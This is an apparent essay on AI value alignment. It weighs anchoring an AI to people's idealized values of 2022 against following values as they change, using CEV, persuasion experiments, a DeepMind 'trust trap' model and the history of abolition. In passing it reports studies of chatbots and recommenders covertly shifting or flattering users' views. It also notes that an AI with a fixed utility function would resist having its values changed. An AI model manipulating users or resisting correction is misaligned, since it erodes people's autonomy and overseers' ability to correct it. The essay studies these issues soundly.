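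*Moral Disagreement and Arational Convergence* examines Smith's argument and looks for explanations of the agreement that don't appeal to objective moral facts. Forethought's essay gives an example of how people can come to agree without better reasoning. The Mormon Church endorsed polygamy until 1890, when its president announced a revelation against it after intense pressure from the US government. Most Mormons now disapprove of polygamy. If pressure produced an agreement, we can't assume that better information and more careful thought would produce it.

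Forethought also argues that long reflection could drive people apart. Two people who set off from the same spot in slightly different directions will be close together after ten metres but far apart after a hundred miles. Humanity has done very little moral reflection so far, so the agreement we see today may be like the walkers' closeness after ten metres. The method of reflection also leaves many choices open, such as how much weight to give intuitions compared with simple principles.

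A forum post, *CEV: coherence versus extrapolation*, raises a related worry about the scale of decisions. A fundamentalist Christian, a Marxist and an extreme libertarian may behave much alike in daily life, because their ideologies offer little guidance on whether to be polite or kind. They differ much more over large decisions, many of which a powerful AI would face. The two Ruths might eventually agree about the care home and still want very different things for civilization.

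Forethought's essay is about whether people with very different starting points would agree closely enough to achieve most of the value the future could hold. The anchor raises a slightly different question, because the populations of 2022 and 2026 consist mostly of the same people, and a designer would apply the same method to both. The two populations are therefore more likely to converge than strangers are, though the image of the walkers shows that starting close together doesn't guarantee it.

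Yudkowsky wasn't sure whether different reasonable ways of defining volition would lead to one result or several. He was willing to accept any of several results as long as the world was a good place to live. On that view, a difference between the 2022 result and the 2026 result may not matter, unless the influence of chatbots leads to a bad result and idealization fails to correct it.

### A calculation with learning and distortion

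Idealization could correct part of the problem, but the dilemma covers only complete success and failure. Living people may also have learned things since 2022 that the earlier population would have to learn. A toy calculation, with invented numbers and not taken from any published work, can show how these considerations trade off.

Let $L$ be the amount of real learning that separates living people from the anchor, and let $D$ be the amount of distortion that AI has added since the cutoff. In Ruth's case, $L$ includes what she found out about caring for someone with dementia, and $D$ includes any conviction that she lost without a reason. The ideal result would include all of the learning and none of the distortion. Idealization moves both populations towards it but leaves a fraction $r_L$ of the learning gap and a fraction $r_D$ of the distortion. The remaining errors are

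$$E_{\text{anchor}} = r_L L \qquad\text{and}\qquad E_{\text{living}} = r_D D$$

Suppose $L = 6$, $D = 4$ and $r_D = 0.5$, so that idealization removes half of the distortion.

| Fraction of the learning gap that remains ($r_L$) | Error from the anchor | Error from living people | Better starting point |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 1.2 | 2.0 | Anchor |
| 0.33 | 2.0 | 2.0 | Neither |
| 0.5 | 3.0 | 2.0 | Living people |

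The anchor does better if idealization can supply at least two-thirds of the missing learning. If idealization removes all the distortion, $r_D$ is zero and the anchor can at best tie, which is the first half of the dilemma. If idealization is as good at supplying learning as it is at removing distortion, living people are the better starting point whenever what they have learned ($L$) is greater than what AI has distorted ($D$).

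Supporters of the anchor therefore need to argue either that the distortion is large or that it is harder to remove than ignorance. The second claim is somewhat plausible, because an AI can give the Ruth of 2022 a list of facts about dementia, but to correct the Ruth of 2026, it first has to work out which of her changes were distortions. It is harder to say how much moral learning a list of facts and arguments can replace, and $r_L$ largely depends on the answer.

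The first claim looks weaker on current evidence, because experiments have found only a brief shift in basic values. If we reduce $D$ from 4 to 0.5 and leave everything else the same, the error from living people falls to 0.25. The anchor then does better only if idealization leaves less than about 4% of the learning gap.

The calculation leaves out the difficulty of modelling people from old records. In the first row of the table, an extra error of 0.8 from poor records would be enough to remove the anchor's advantage. The calculation also assumes that idealization makes gaps smaller. If reflection can move people's values further apart, as Forethought argues, $r_L$ or $r_D$ could be greater than one, and even a small gap in learning or a small distortion could lead to a large error.

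### How hard AI influence is to undo

Nobody can measure $r_D$ for a full idealization, but researchers have tested whether people resist AI influence once they are warned about it. These experiments are relevant because understanding oneself better is part of idealization, though a short warning is a very weak version of idealization.

Biased AI writing assistants can shift people's attitudes without their noticing. *Biased AI Writing Assistants Shift Users' Attitudes on Societal Issues* reports two experiments in which 2,582 participants wrote about social issues with a biased assistant. The issues included the death penalty and whether people with felony convictions should be allowed to vote, according to Science News' *AI auto-complete may subtly shape views on social issues*. The assistant influenced people more than the same suggestions did as static text, perhaps because participants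 had worked the suggestions into their own writing. Warning participants before or after the task did not reduce the effect, and Mor Naaman, one of the researchers, told Scientific American that "nothing helped".

Other warnings have worked. In *Warning people about the risk of AI error mitigates human acquisition of AI bias*, Vicente and Matute (2026) gave participants medical tasks with an AI that was sometimes wrong. Participants followed fewer of its bad suggestions and picked up less of its bias when the researchers emphasized its risk of error instead of its accuracy. But unlike these tasks, Ruth's question about her father may not have a correct answer.

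*Perceived political bias in large language models reduces persuasive abilities* describes an experiment with 2,144 Americans whose views on an economic policy differed from the consensus among economists. ChatGPT, instructed to stay truthful, tried to persuade them of the consensus view. Telling some participants beforehand that its training data favoured the opposing political party made it less persuasive. If the consensus was right, this warning made people less likely to learn something true. Distrust of AI can reduce both distortion and learning, so a good idealization would need to separate the two.

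Most of the successful warnings came before the AI could influence anyone. Idealization from living people would have to undo influence afterwards, and the only one of these experiments that tested a later warning found no benefit, which gives the anchor some support. But an idealized Ruth would have much more than a warning, because she would know which conversations changed her mind and how, and would have time to consider whether she had been given any good reasons.

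### Replies on behalf of the anchor

Supporters can reply to the dilemma that the anchor is insurance, since we don't know how well idealization will work. If it works perfectly, both populations lead to the same result, so choosing the earlier one does no harm. If it works badly, the earlier population at least doesn't carry the distortion. But the toy calculation shows that choosing the earlier population can make the result worse if idealization removes distortion well and supplies missing learning badly.

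A stronger reply is that a distortion can lead people to approve of it. Under CEV, the Ruth of 2026 would judge whether to keep the changes that chatbots made in her. If those changes include greater trust in chatbots, she may want to keep them for that reason. Extra facts might not help, since she could know exactly what happened and still approve. The Ruth of 2022 would judge by standards that chatbots had not yet affected. But starting from her 2022 values can't protect her from a misleading argument that would persuade her in either year, because the earlier Ruth would also hear new arguments during idealization.

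The 2022 anchor may also be easier to agree on, because nobody can now manipulate the people of 2022. This fits Yudkowsky's aim of giving people nothing to fight over. If an AI is instead going to serve living people's idealized values, anyone who controls a popular chatbot has a reason to change those values first, and a government could affect the result by deciding whose lives to extend.

If the chosen date were last month, nobody could now change people's values as of that date either, but people who expected such a choice could already have used chatbots to prepare for it. It is much less likely that anyone in early 2022 was trying to influence a future extrapolation.

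People can still manipulate the evidence. An AI would have to learn about Ruth's earlier values from surveys, messages and other records. Somebody could delete some of these, forge others, or argue that the people who left the most records were unrepresentative. Independent copies would make tampering easier to detect, but they wouldn't settle disputes about interpretation. Researchers can at least ask living people follow-up questions.

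An early cutoff date makes people's values harder to tamper with, but it also gives rival groups the date itself to argue about. Arbital's physicists can agree on a method partly because neither knows what answer it will give. Anyone choosing a cutoff date already knows roughly how public opinion has changed, so a group can favour a year when more people shared its views. If acceptance of care homes had been rising for decades, someone who opposed them might propose 1990 and give the influence of television as the reason. The present is less arbitrary, although designers would still have to pick a moment, since people are born and die while the procedure runs.

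## The case for a target that moves with people

Some researchers want AI to follow people's values as they change, rather than as they were at one chosen moment, because any record of those values goes out of date. Ruth might look after her father for a winter and come to care about their time together in a way she couldn't have imagined beforehand. The philosopher L. A. Paul argued in 2014 that some experiences transform people like this. In *AI Value Alignment for Evolving Social Norms*, Nenad Tomašev, Matija Franklin and Simon Osindero of Google DeepMind add that an AI that holds people to their current values may keep them from such experiences.

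There may not be a settled set of values to record. In *Constructive Alignment*, Max Kanwal and Caryn Tran review evidence that people partly construct their preferences while answering questions about them. In classic experiments, people liked a medical treatment better when they were told its survival rate than when they were told the equivalent death rate. The question Ruth answered in 2022 mentioned her spare room, and she might have answered differently if it had mentioned her job instead. An idealized Ruth would consider both, but a frozen target would keep whichever answer she happened to give.

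### How an out-of-date record holds people back

The model that Tomašev and colleagues built gives every user a personal assistant. It tracks three quantities, each of which is a list of numbers representing a set of values:

- $V$ is what the user values.
- $M$ is the assistant's record of what the user values.
- $E$ is the environment, meaning the values that would serve the user best under current social conditions.

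If families get smaller and people retire later, for example, looking after a parent at home becomes harder, and $E$ moves towards accepting care homes. The record and the user then change at each step:

$$M_{t+1} = M_t + \lambda\,(V_t - M_t)$$

$$V_{t+1} = V_t + \alpha\,(M_t - V_t) + w\,(E_t - V_t)$$

The learning rate, $\lambda$, is the fraction of the gap between the assistant's record of the user's values and the user's actual values that the assistant closes at each step. The strength of the AI's influence on the user is $\alpha$, which the paper calls "alignment strength" because it assumes that people trust an assistant more, and let it influence them more, when it sticks closely to its record of their values. How quickly the user learns from experience is $w$. The full model also pulls users towards their neighbours' values and adds small random changes.

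Because the record is an average of the user's past values, the assistant pulls the user back towards them. It might keep reminding Ruth of the duty she felt in 2022. The anchor is meant to address the worry that AI will change people, but here the AI does harm by keeping them as they were.

Suppose the environment moves at a constant speed $v$. Eventually the user and the record move at that speed too, each a fixed distance behind. The record moves only by closing a fraction $\lambda$ of its gap, so it has to trail the user by $v/\lambda$. The assistant therefore pulls the user back by $\alpha v/\lambda$ at every step. To keep up, the user must learn enough from the environment to cover both the drift and the pull, which requires a gap of

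$$E - V = \frac{v}{w}\left(1 + \frac{\alpha}{\lambda}\right)$$

With the paper's default settings ($w = 0.05$, $\alpha = \lambda = 0.1$), the gap is $40v$, so the user's values suit the conditions of 40 steps earlier. Changing only the assistant gives these results:

| Assistant | Lag behind a steadily moving environment | Time to close 90% of the gap after one sudden change |
|---|---|---|
| Has no influence ($\alpha = 0$) | 20 steps | About 45 steps |
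| Updates its record at the default rate ($\lambda = 0.1$) | 40 steps | About 100 steps |
| Updates its record slowly ($\lambda = 0.01$) | 220 steps | About 600 steps |
| Never updates its record ($\lambda = 0$) | Grows without limit | Never: the user stops a third of the way |

An assistant that never updates its record keeps pulling the user's values back towards their starting point, and the pull gets stronger the further they move. Her values end up moving at a third of the environment's speed. After 1,000 steps, they suit the conditions of about 670 steps earlier, and the gap is still growing.

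Users may not notice the problem. In the model, people stop using an assistant if its record differs too much from their own values, but they don't compare the record with the environment. At the default drift of 0.002 per step, a user whose assistant updates slowly is 220 steps behind and still relies on the assistant about 82% of the time. Tomašev and colleagues call this a trust trap. Flattery makes the trap worse, because a flattering assistant seems closer to the user's values than it is.

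They also simulated 1,000 users over 10,000 steps, representing each user's values with 60 numbers. Stronger AI influence left users worse adapted to a drifting environment. In a shorter run of 150 steps, the environment jumped at step 30. Users with weak AI influence ($\alpha = 0.1$) recovered quickly, while those with strong influence ($\alpha = 0.5$) stayed badly adapted and kept using their assistants. In other runs, recovery times rose sharply when $\alpha$ was above 0.25 and $\lambda$ was below 0.1.

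The delay can spread to institutions if they respond to what people value. If institutions adjust to public values as fast as people learn from experience, then by the paper's formula, society changes at half the speed that outside pressures alone would produce. With default assistants it changes at a third of that speed, and with slowly updating ones at a twelfth.

The paper's remedy is an assistant that reduces its influence and updates its record faster whenever the user falls behind. Reducing the influence alone doesn't work well, because the old record pulls the user back once the influence returns. But the assistant has to know how far the user is from $E$, and according to the paper, a real system could only estimate this from indirect signals.

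### Fit with the environment

This model treats the environment as right by definition, so a user does better the closer her values are to $E$, however $E$ changes. Suppose a government starts rewarding people who inform on their neighbours. Someone who still refuses would have a large gap between her values and $E$, and an assistant that supported her refusal would count as harmful. Tomašev and colleagues acknowledge this limitation. They mention the erosion of human rights protections as a change people might do well to resist, and say strong alignment with past preferences could protect them. So "lock-in" in their results means that people's values no longer suit their circumstances, which may or may not be a moral loss.

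The model also leaves out the danger that the anchor is meant to prevent, which is that chatbots could push people's values in a new direction. The basic assistant has no values of its own and only repeats what the user used to think. The equations include nothing like the effect found by Rahman and colleagues, in which three different chatbots briefly pushed people in nearly the same direction. If a chatbot did push people in a new direction, a fast-updating record would follow them.

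The assistant in the model also can't teach anyone anything. The term $1 + \alpha/\lambda$ is never less than one, so even an assistant that updates instantly can only reduce the lag to 20 steps, the same as without AI. A real assistant might help Ruth adapt sooner by explaining the facts about dementia care.

One extension of the model, in which developers give every assistant the same fixed set of values, comes closer to a frozen target. The assistant's record becomes a mixture of those values and the user's. If the two have equal weight and the other settings stay at their defaults, a user in an unchanging environment settles halfway between the values that suit her circumstances and the developers' values. Without the fixed values, she would adapt completely to her circumstances. An AI that served the people of 2022 might have a similar effect on everyone who talked to it, unless its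 designers limited its influence.

But unlike a frozen target, the anchor can keep up with changing conditions through idealization. Much of what moves $E$ consists of facts, such as how many siblings can share the care and how long people have to work, and the idealized Ruth of 2022 can learn all of these. An idealized anchor need not lag where fitting present conditions only requires knowing about them. The model is therefore much better evidence against a frozen target than against the anchor.

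### Deciding which changes to follow

Measuring people's values again doesn't show why their answers have changed. In *Moral Change or Noise?*, Keswani, Cousins and colleagues (2025) asked people which of two hypothetical patients should receive a kidney. The patients differed in up to eight ways, including how many children depended on them and how long they had been waiting. Each session had 60 comparisons, including six that came up twice in every session. Among the 404 people who completed at least three sessions, answers to the repeated comparisons changed about 6% to 20% of the time on average, and more often when the choice was difficult. The sessions spanned at most about two weeks, and none involved a chatbot trying to persuade participants.

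Some participants relied on fewer considerations as the sessions went on. Keswani and colleagues point out that they may have been getting tired, in which case an AI should ignore the change. Or they may have been working out what mattered to them, in which case it should follow the later answers. Records of people's choices fit both explanations. Ignoring all change also has a drawback, since models trained on one session's answers generally became less accurate over time for the least consistent participants.

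Waiting to see whether a change lasts would remove some of the noise but not the influence. Teng and colleagues used a covertly persuasive chatbot to shift people's moral judgments, and those judgments were still different two weeks later. A survey taken then to update a moving target would have recorded the chatbot's influence as the participants' values.

*Who's in Charge?* (2026), a study of how people use language models in practice, offers a working rule for telling learning from distortion. Under this rule, a user has learned something if she reflects on the AI's view, integrates it thoughtfully and feels that the result represents her own values, even if she has changed her position. It also doesn't count as distortion when the AI helps her put into words values she already held. The rule is sensible for classifying single conversations but less useful for Ruth, because years of sympathetic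 replies could leave her feeling that the new view is entirely her own. It also requires the distortion to come from the conversation under review, so it could miss a slow change spread across many conversations.

### Conditions for acceptable change

Kanwal and Tran would regulate how AI changes people's preferences. They describe preferences as having several layers, from passing wants and practical goals to a person's identity and abstract values. The AI tries to increase people's well-being, which it can only estimate, and has to meet five conditions while doing so:

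- Inner coherence: the AI should not create lasting conflict between the layers. If Ruth still thinks of herself as a devoted daughter, an AI that keeps encouraging her to put her career first may fail this condition.
- Reflective endorsement: looking back, the person should approve of how things went.
- Bounded influence: the AI should not move her preferences too far from where they would have gone under some baseline, such as minimal intervention or, in education, a human tutor.
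- Epistemic integrity: the AI should not make her factual beliefs less accurate. This condition doesn't cover moral disagreements.
- Empowerment under uncertainty: the less sure the AI is about what she wants, the more it should keep her options open.

For bounded influence, they measure the distance $\Delta_t$ between the preferences they would expect with the AI and those they would expect under the baseline. They then limit both the total over time and the distance at each moment:

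$$\sum_{t=0}^{T} \Delta_t \le B \qquad\text{and}\qquad \Delta_t \le \delta_{\max}$$

Suppose Ruth's sense of duty would fall by one point a month anyway, and falls by two points a month when she uses a chatbot. The gap is 1 point after the first month and 12 after a year, and the monthly gaps add up to 78. If $B$ is 50, the total passes that limit in the tenth month, when it reaches 55. Kanwal and Tran intend $\delta_{\max}$ to control the speed of change, but as written it limits only the size of the gap, so it would allow a sudden jump to just below $\delta_{\max}$.

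The conditions can make up for one another's weaknesses. Reflective endorsement alone lets the later Ruth judge the process that produced her, so an AI could pass by making her approve. Bounded influence limits how far the AI can go to win that approval. But the paper leaves others to choose the limits and the baseline. Loose limits would permit a good deal of distortion, while very tight ones would stop an AI from helping Ruth give up a prejudice unless she would have given it up anyway.

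### What people would value without AI's influence

Another option is to serve the values that people would hold today if AI had never influenced them. This counterfactual target would move with people. It would include whatever Ruth had learned by 2026 from her friends, her job and her father's illness, and leave out only the effects of chatbots.

Carroll, Dragan and colleagues (2022), in *Estimating and Penalizing Induced Preference Shifts in Recommender Systems*, tried something similar on a small scale. They trained a model on records of simulated users' choices, then used it to predict how the users' preferences would change under different recommender systems. They approximated having no recommender with one that picked items at random, and called the resulting changes "natural preference shifts". A recommender trained to maximize long-term engagement made users' preferences converge,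 while under random recommendations they stayed more varied and drifted in the opposite direction. Penalizing a recommender for moving users away from this natural path reduced the unwanted shifts in the simulation.

They could check their predictions because they had written the rules for how the simulated users changed. Nobody has such rules for real people, and there is no obvious equivalent of the random recommender for a whole society. Comparing Ruth with people who never use chatbots wouldn't be enough, because those people may have avoided chatbots because of their values, and they live among friends, journalists and employers who use chatbots.

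It is also unclear whether designers should imagine away the whole technology or only its conversations with people. The choice could affect what the counterfactual Ruth values, because in a world without AI she might have a different job and her father might have a different doctor.

To construct the counterfactual target, designers would probably have to take people as they were before chatbots and forecast how they would have changed. They would therefore need the same evidence as for the pre-AI anchor, plus a forecast. That forecast would include any change that advertising caused, whether or not Ruth would make that change on reflection.

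### Eight ways to choose the judge

*AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions*, which contains the case of Bob and the conspiracy theories, compares eight objectives for an AI whose user's preferences can change. It finds that, in general, each one either permits unwanted influence or is too cautious.

| Objective | Whose values score the AI's actions | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
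| Real-time reward | The person's at each step | Rewards the AI for making people easier to satisfy |
| Final reward | The person's at the end | Ignores earlier objections to being changed |
| Initial reward | The person's at the start | Can lock those values in and leave the later person unhappy |
| Natural shifts reward | Those the person would have had at each step without the AI | Gives up on improving people's values beyond what would happen anyway |
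| Constrained real-time reward | The person's at each step, provided the AI hasn't altered how they develop | May permit little except inaction |
| Myopic reward | The person's at each step, with no planning ahead | Still rewards quick influence and makes the AI less capable |
| Privileged reward | One chosen set | Someone has to justify the choice |
| ParetoUD | Every set the person could come to have | May permit only inaction |

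A moving target is closest to real-time reward, and the counterfactual target is natural shifts reward. The constrained version of real-time reward follows people's current values but forbids the AI to affect them. In most of the paper's examples, the only policy it recommends is to do nothing, which limits its use as a repair for a moving target. Kanwal and Tran's influence budget is a looser form of the same constraint, and setting it to zero would bring back much of this problem. ParetoUD (Pareto unambiguous desirability) left only inaction in Bob's case because one possible self who strongly objects can block almost anything.

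The paper demonstrates these failures with small invented cases, which prove that each objective can go wrong but don't show how often it would in practice. The authors are cautiously optimistic because people without a theory that settles every case still manage to help friends and relatives whose values change. But a parent or teacher can do this partly by judging which changes are good for someone, and none of the eight objectives supplies that judgment by itself.

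### Using the anchor to judge change

Supporters of the anchor can offer the idealized people of 2022 as an independent test of changes in values, since chatbots haven't influenced them. Ruth's own approval isn't independent, because AI can influence that too. Nor is a change in her values good just because it suits her circumstances or would have happened anyway. Under this proposal, the AI would follow living people's values, but would count a change only if those idealized people would accept how it came about.

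The Ruth of 2022 would presumably accept a change that came from learning about broken nights or hearing a good argument, but she would reject one that came from years of flattery. She might also accept whatever values she gained from looking after her father for a winter, even though she couldn't have predicted them. This combination therefore handles transformative experiences better than an anchor that depends on working out her final values in advance.

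In *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment*, Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues (2024) explain why working out the final values may not be enough. People sometimes change by drifting, by deliberately taking up a new way of life, or by adapting to an oppressive situation. Their later preferences are then no more informed or rational than their earlier ones, so more information won't decide between the two. A judge who looks at how the change happened could still distinguish deliberately taking up a new way of life from adapting to oppression.

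Zhi-Xuan and colleagues propose instead aligning an AI with standards for its role, such as those of a good assistant, negotiated by the people it affects. People could renegotiate these standards as society changed, so there would be no need for a cutoff date. But if chatbots had already influenced the negotiators, they might agree to standards that permit that same kind of influence.

Judging changes by the standards of 2022 has its own problems. The AI would need to know what caused each change, and even Ruth can't tell. The people of 2022 also had almost no experience of long conversations with persuasive machines, so most of their opinion of such conversations would have to come from idealization. They could be wrong about which influences to trust. In 1900, for example, many husbands would have dismissed another man's support for women's suffrage because he got it from pamphlets they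 thought no respectable person should read.

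## Whether idealization answers the moral-progress objection

The moral-progress objection to the pre-AI anchor is that serving the values of a past date preserves the moral mistakes of that date. An AI that served the husbands of 1900 as they were would have kept opposing women's suffrage for as long as it ran. Arbital makes the same point with the ancient Greeks. If they had built a superintelligence and given it their own values, it would have aimed at glorious deaths in battle, and it would have been powerful enough to continue even if later generations hated the result.

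The Greeks would not have noticed anything wrong with their own values, and the people of 2022 may be in the same position. Yudkowsky imagines our horror at realizing that some practice we thought normal and harmless is a crime, as slavery was. His candidates include keeping chimpanzees in cages and sending children to school. We can't simply remove such mistakes from the record of 2022 beforehand, because we probably still share them.

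Slavery is a good test of the objection because almost everyone now agrees that abolition was progress, and historians know a lot about how it happened. Suppose somebody had anchored a powerful AI to the British people of 1780. One of them was John Newton, who had worked in the slave trade. The University of Bath's *Movements must be built from the bottom up* describes him as a deeply religious man who had no scruples about the trade at the time. He came to look back on it with horror only later in life, when abolitionists had begun to challenge it seriously. An AI that served the British of 1780 without idealizing their values would presumably have continued the slave trade. The anchor's supporters have to show that idealizing those values would have led the AI to end it.

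### What a frozen target does well

A frozen target is easier to check than an idealized one. If Ruth's answers from 2022 are on file, an auditor can compare them with what the AI does, but idealization provides nothing so simple to compare. Arbital gives the example of Greeks who build an AI to idealize their values and look at its plans before letting it act. They are horrified to see no glorious deaths and override the AI, which defeats the purpose of idealizing. If they choose not to look, they may miss a programming error that turns their world into paperclips. With a frozen target, they could look at the plans without this problem, because a future without glorious deaths would be a sign that the AI was broken.

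A frozen target is also hard to tamper with. Yudkowsky points out that an AI that maximizes a constant utility function, a fixed scale of how good each outcome is, will not let anyone change that function, because a future in which it pursues something else usually scores worse on its present scale. Nobody could talk such an AI out of its values with a clever argument, but if those values had accepted slavery, the abolitionists couldn't have changed them either.

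Even people who think the values of 2022 were right should worry about what the record leaves out. Yudkowsky pictures human values as a sum of several hundred components, $U_1(x) + U_2(x) + U_3(x) + \dots$, where $x$ is an outcome. An AI with ten rules might pursue rough approximations of the first ten components and ignore the rest, keeping people safe but taking away their liberty. A survey with questions for Ruth about care homes but none about privacy would have the same defect. Freezing therefore works much better for a few prohibitions that people are very unlikely to regret, such as a ban on killing, than for a full account of what people want.

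### Progress without a fixed destination

Arbital's reply to the objection begins with the question of what the Greeks should have done instead. They could have noticed that people sometimes change their minds and that they themselves might be wrong. They could also have named the kinds of change they would trust: learning facts, hearing more arguments and understanding themselves better. Telling the AI to do what is right would not have helped, because it would still need a way to work out what that is. The Greeks also couldn't have named modern values as the goal, because they didn't know them.

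Suppose a Greek soldier wants to die gloriously. He learns how quickly people forget most of the dead, hears an argument that his city needs farmers more than heroes, and realizes that he really wants other men's admiration and could get it without dying. He might then stop wanting a glorious death, even though nobody programmed the AI to disapprove of it.

Idealization only works if the Greeks imagine the right changes to themselves. They might have asked what they would want if they were braver, and that could have led them back to valuing combat. The case for imagining themselves with more knowledge is stronger, because true beliefs help people achieve almost any aim. But choosing knowledge still requires a judgement about what improves a person, and that judgement may reflect the time in which it is made.

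The philosopher David Enoch argued in 2005 that people who think our desires determine what is good for us have no good reason to idealize those desires. We change the battery in a watch because there is a correct time for it to show. If the watch determined the time, any reading would be correct and a new battery would not improve it. Similarly, if wanting something makes it good for a person, it is unclear why anyone should correct that person's wants first.

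David Sobel (2009), in *Subjectivism and Idealization*, replies that idealization is meant to give people a more accurate idea of what they are choosing. Someone who wants to know her favourite ice cream can clean her palate between tastes and try the flavours in different orders. She learns more about what each one is like to eat, without assuming that one flavour is correct. Sobel is writing about what is good for a person, but his reply also gives an anchor's designer a reason to tell Ruth what dementia care involves. It gives much less reason to make her kinder or braver. If the end of slavery depended on people becoming kinder, and not just better informed, idealization needs a further justification.

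### Facts and arguments about slavery

Part of the case for slavery was factually wrong. In the Prindle Institute for Ethics podcast *Learning From History with Elizabeth Anderson* (2018), Anderson, a philosopher, describes books in which American slaveholders claimed that enslaved people were happier and better treated than wage workers in the North. She answers that a steady stream of enslaved people escaped to the North, while no stream of free workers went south and asked to be enslaved. Idealization handles this sort of error well, because a slaveholder who fully understood why people ran away could not go on believing that they were content.

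Newton is a harder case. He had seen the slave trade himself, so he must have known more about it than most of the people who later campaigned against it. More facts about slave ships would probably have made little difference to him.

Better self-knowledge might have done more to change slaveholders' views. Anderson says that many slaveholders thought they were doing right, but their interests biased their reasoning. An AI that could examine a slaveholder's mind might find that he believed enslaved people were content because he profited from believing it. If he also believed that a fair man doesn't let money decide such questions, his own standards would require him to give up the belief. Without such a standard, idealization would have much less basis for changing his view.

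Arguments alone sometimes changed people's minds. Furman University's *Furman's Legacy of Slavery* describes William Henry Brisbane, a South Carolina slaveholder who defended slavery as editor of a Baptist newspaper in 1835. He tried and failed to refute the antislavery position of Francis Wayland, a prominent Baptist educator. The more he studied the Bible, the less he could reconcile slavery with it. After two arrests and threats from a mob, he freed the people he had enslaved and moved to Cincinnati. An AI that idealized the Brisbane of 1835 could have reached the same conclusion, because he already accepted the Bible's authority and only had to see what followed from it.

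Other people followed the arguments only part of the way. The French philosopher Nicolas de Condorcet wanted to abolish slavery, but so gradually that most people born into it in his day would have stayed enslaved for decades. He feared economic collapse and the ruin of slaveholders. Yet he demanded equal rights for women immediately. Anderson takes the difference as evidence of bias. In idealization, Condorcet could be shown both positions and required to find a relevant difference between them or change one. But the idealized reasoning would have to be better than his own, and he was already one of the ablest thinkers of his time.

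### People nobody had asked

Anderson thinks arguments among powerful people could never have been enough. Enslaved people ran away, broke tools, left plantations without a pass and wrote accounts of what had happened to them. She holds that moral principles are those everyone could accept together, so each act of resistance was evidence that a principle permitting slavery was not one of them.

CEV gives weight to excluded people's own wishes, as well as letting others hear them. An AI anchored to everyone alive in 1780 would have started from the values of enslaved people as well as their owners, and it would have taken into account how strongly enslaved people held their wishes. An AI anchored only to members of Parliament would have given weight to those wishes only if the members cared about what enslaved people said. How well an anchor allows for moral progress therefore depends on who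 is in it as well as on its date. Chimpanzees and people not yet born are outside the population of 2022, so they would still depend on the sympathy of those inside it.

Protest complicates the case because a designer has to decide whether pressure belongs in an idealization. According to the Prindle Institute for Ethics podcast, abolitionists organized petitions and boycotted sugar, and Anderson argues that such disruption is necessary because powerful people can ignore their critics without it. But pressure can also produce agreement without better reasoning, as it did when the Mormon Church gave up polygamy.

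Idealization could keep the information that a protest gives and leave out the pressure it applies. A planter can learn from a sugar boycott how many people find slavery intolerable and what they will give up to oppose it. He also loses money, which is no reason to think slavery wrong. Real planters might have ignored the information if they had lost no money, but an idealized planter has to take it in. This seems a good answer to Anderson, as long as the AI models him as really listening. If it merely presented him with the information, he could remain as untroubled as the planters who heard it at the time.

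### Living under new rules

People often deliberate carefully, make a choice and regret it once they have to live with it. Anderson concludes that imagined deliberation is even less reliable than actual deliberation, because people take it less seriously. In her view, societies make moral progress partly through experiments in living, in which people try new rules and find out whether they can accept them.

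The end of slavery brought many such experiments. *Damon's Case and the Meaning of British Antislavery* explains that most Britons who supported emancipation thought freed people would have to learn the value of wages and hard work. The Emancipation Act, which took effect in 1834, forbade most of the tactics freed people might have used to bargain, including working slowly. Elizabeth Anderson (2014), in *The Quest for Free Labor*, examines what happened after slavery in Haiti, Jamaica and the United States, where freed people contested the terms of their work. In all three places, they won more freedom than many white abolitionists' moral arguments would have given them. An AI that had idealized only the abolitionists' values might have ended slavery and still left freed people under close control.

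The results also reached people who had taken no part. In *Emancipation*, an American tract of 1841, William Ellery Channing says that accounts of the emancipated islands moved him to write. The Quaker minister Joseph John Gurney had visited Channing after a winter in the West Indies and later sent him the letters he had published about it. Idealization could easily have given Channing this information, but only after somebody had tried emancipation.

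A sufficiently capable AI might predict how an experiment would turn out. Prices and harvests would be easier to predict than what the freed people of Jamaica would come to accept as free labour, which they worked out by arguing with employers and officials. The AI would have to model these disputes well enough to predict an outcome that surprised even the abolitionists.

An AI anchored in 2022 could instead leave room for real experiments, by letting people try a new arrangement and then telling the idealized people of 2022 how it went. Yudkowsky similarly wants CEV to keep options open where the future depends on decisions that humanity hasn't made yet.

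The cutoff date complicates this. Suppose that in 2024 some families start sharing houses and caring for their elderly parents together. The Ruth of 2022 can learn what the houses cost and how often the parents fall, but she would also want to know whether the families are glad they moved in. Their answers are evidence about people's values after the cutoff, and chatbots may have influenced those values. If the AI leaves the answers out, she loses the most useful result of the experiment. A sensible rule would let her hear the answers as testimony and judge how far to trust them, but would not count the families' later values in the outcome.

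### When the order of arguments matters

The order in which a person hears arguments can change the conclusion he reaches. In a toy example with invented numbers, a member of Parliament in 1790 puts himself at 5 on a scale from 0 (slavery should continue forever) to 10 (it should end immediately). He accepts an argument only if its conclusion is within 3 points of his present view, and then he moves to that conclusion. He will hear four arguments, with conclusions at 0, 2, 7 and 10.

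| Order of the arguments | His view after each one | Where he ends |
|---|---|---|
| 7, 10, 2, 0 | 7, 10, 10, 10 | Immediate abolition |
| 2, 0, 7, 10 | 2, 0, 0, 0 | Permanent slavery |

The outcome depends on whether he hears the argument for 7 or the argument for 2 first. Each comes first in 12 of the 24 possible orders. Hearing all the arguments again would not help, because 7 and 10 are each more than 3 points from both 0 and 2.

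A defender of idealization can say that the man reasons badly, since he judges arguments by how much he already likes their conclusions. An idealized version of him would judge arguments by whether they were sound. That would remove some of the problem, but how convincing an argument seems also depends on what else one believes, which earlier arguments affect, so the order of the arguments may change even an excellent reasoner's conclusions.

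Sobel's ice cream test suggests a precaution. The AI could idealize the man many times, with the arguments in a different order each time, and trust only the conclusions he reaches nearly every time. Ten arguments can be ordered in 3,628,800 ways, so the AI would have to use a sample. In the toy example, the sample would split about evenly, which Yudkowsky would call a large spread. The AI would then have no clear instruction to end slavery, so the precaution that keeps it from acting on an accident of ordering can also leave a moral mistake in place.

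Moral progress can also depend on the accidental order of historical events. In *Making Sense of Moral Change*, Christopher Leslie Brown says that the campaign to persuade Britain to abolish the slave trade began in the late 1780s, and not earlier, broadly because of circumstances created by the American Revolution and its aftermath. An AI that idealized the British of 1770 would not have known that a revolution was coming. If people needed such a shock before they would take the arguments seriously, the AI would have had to find another way to get their attention.

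### Does an ideal adviser speak for the person?

Philosophers debated similar ideas long before CEV. According to ideal-adviser theories, what is good for you is what a fully informed and rational version of you would advise you to want. Kurt Norlin (1995) reviews an article in which the philosopher Connie Rosati attacks these theories in two ways.

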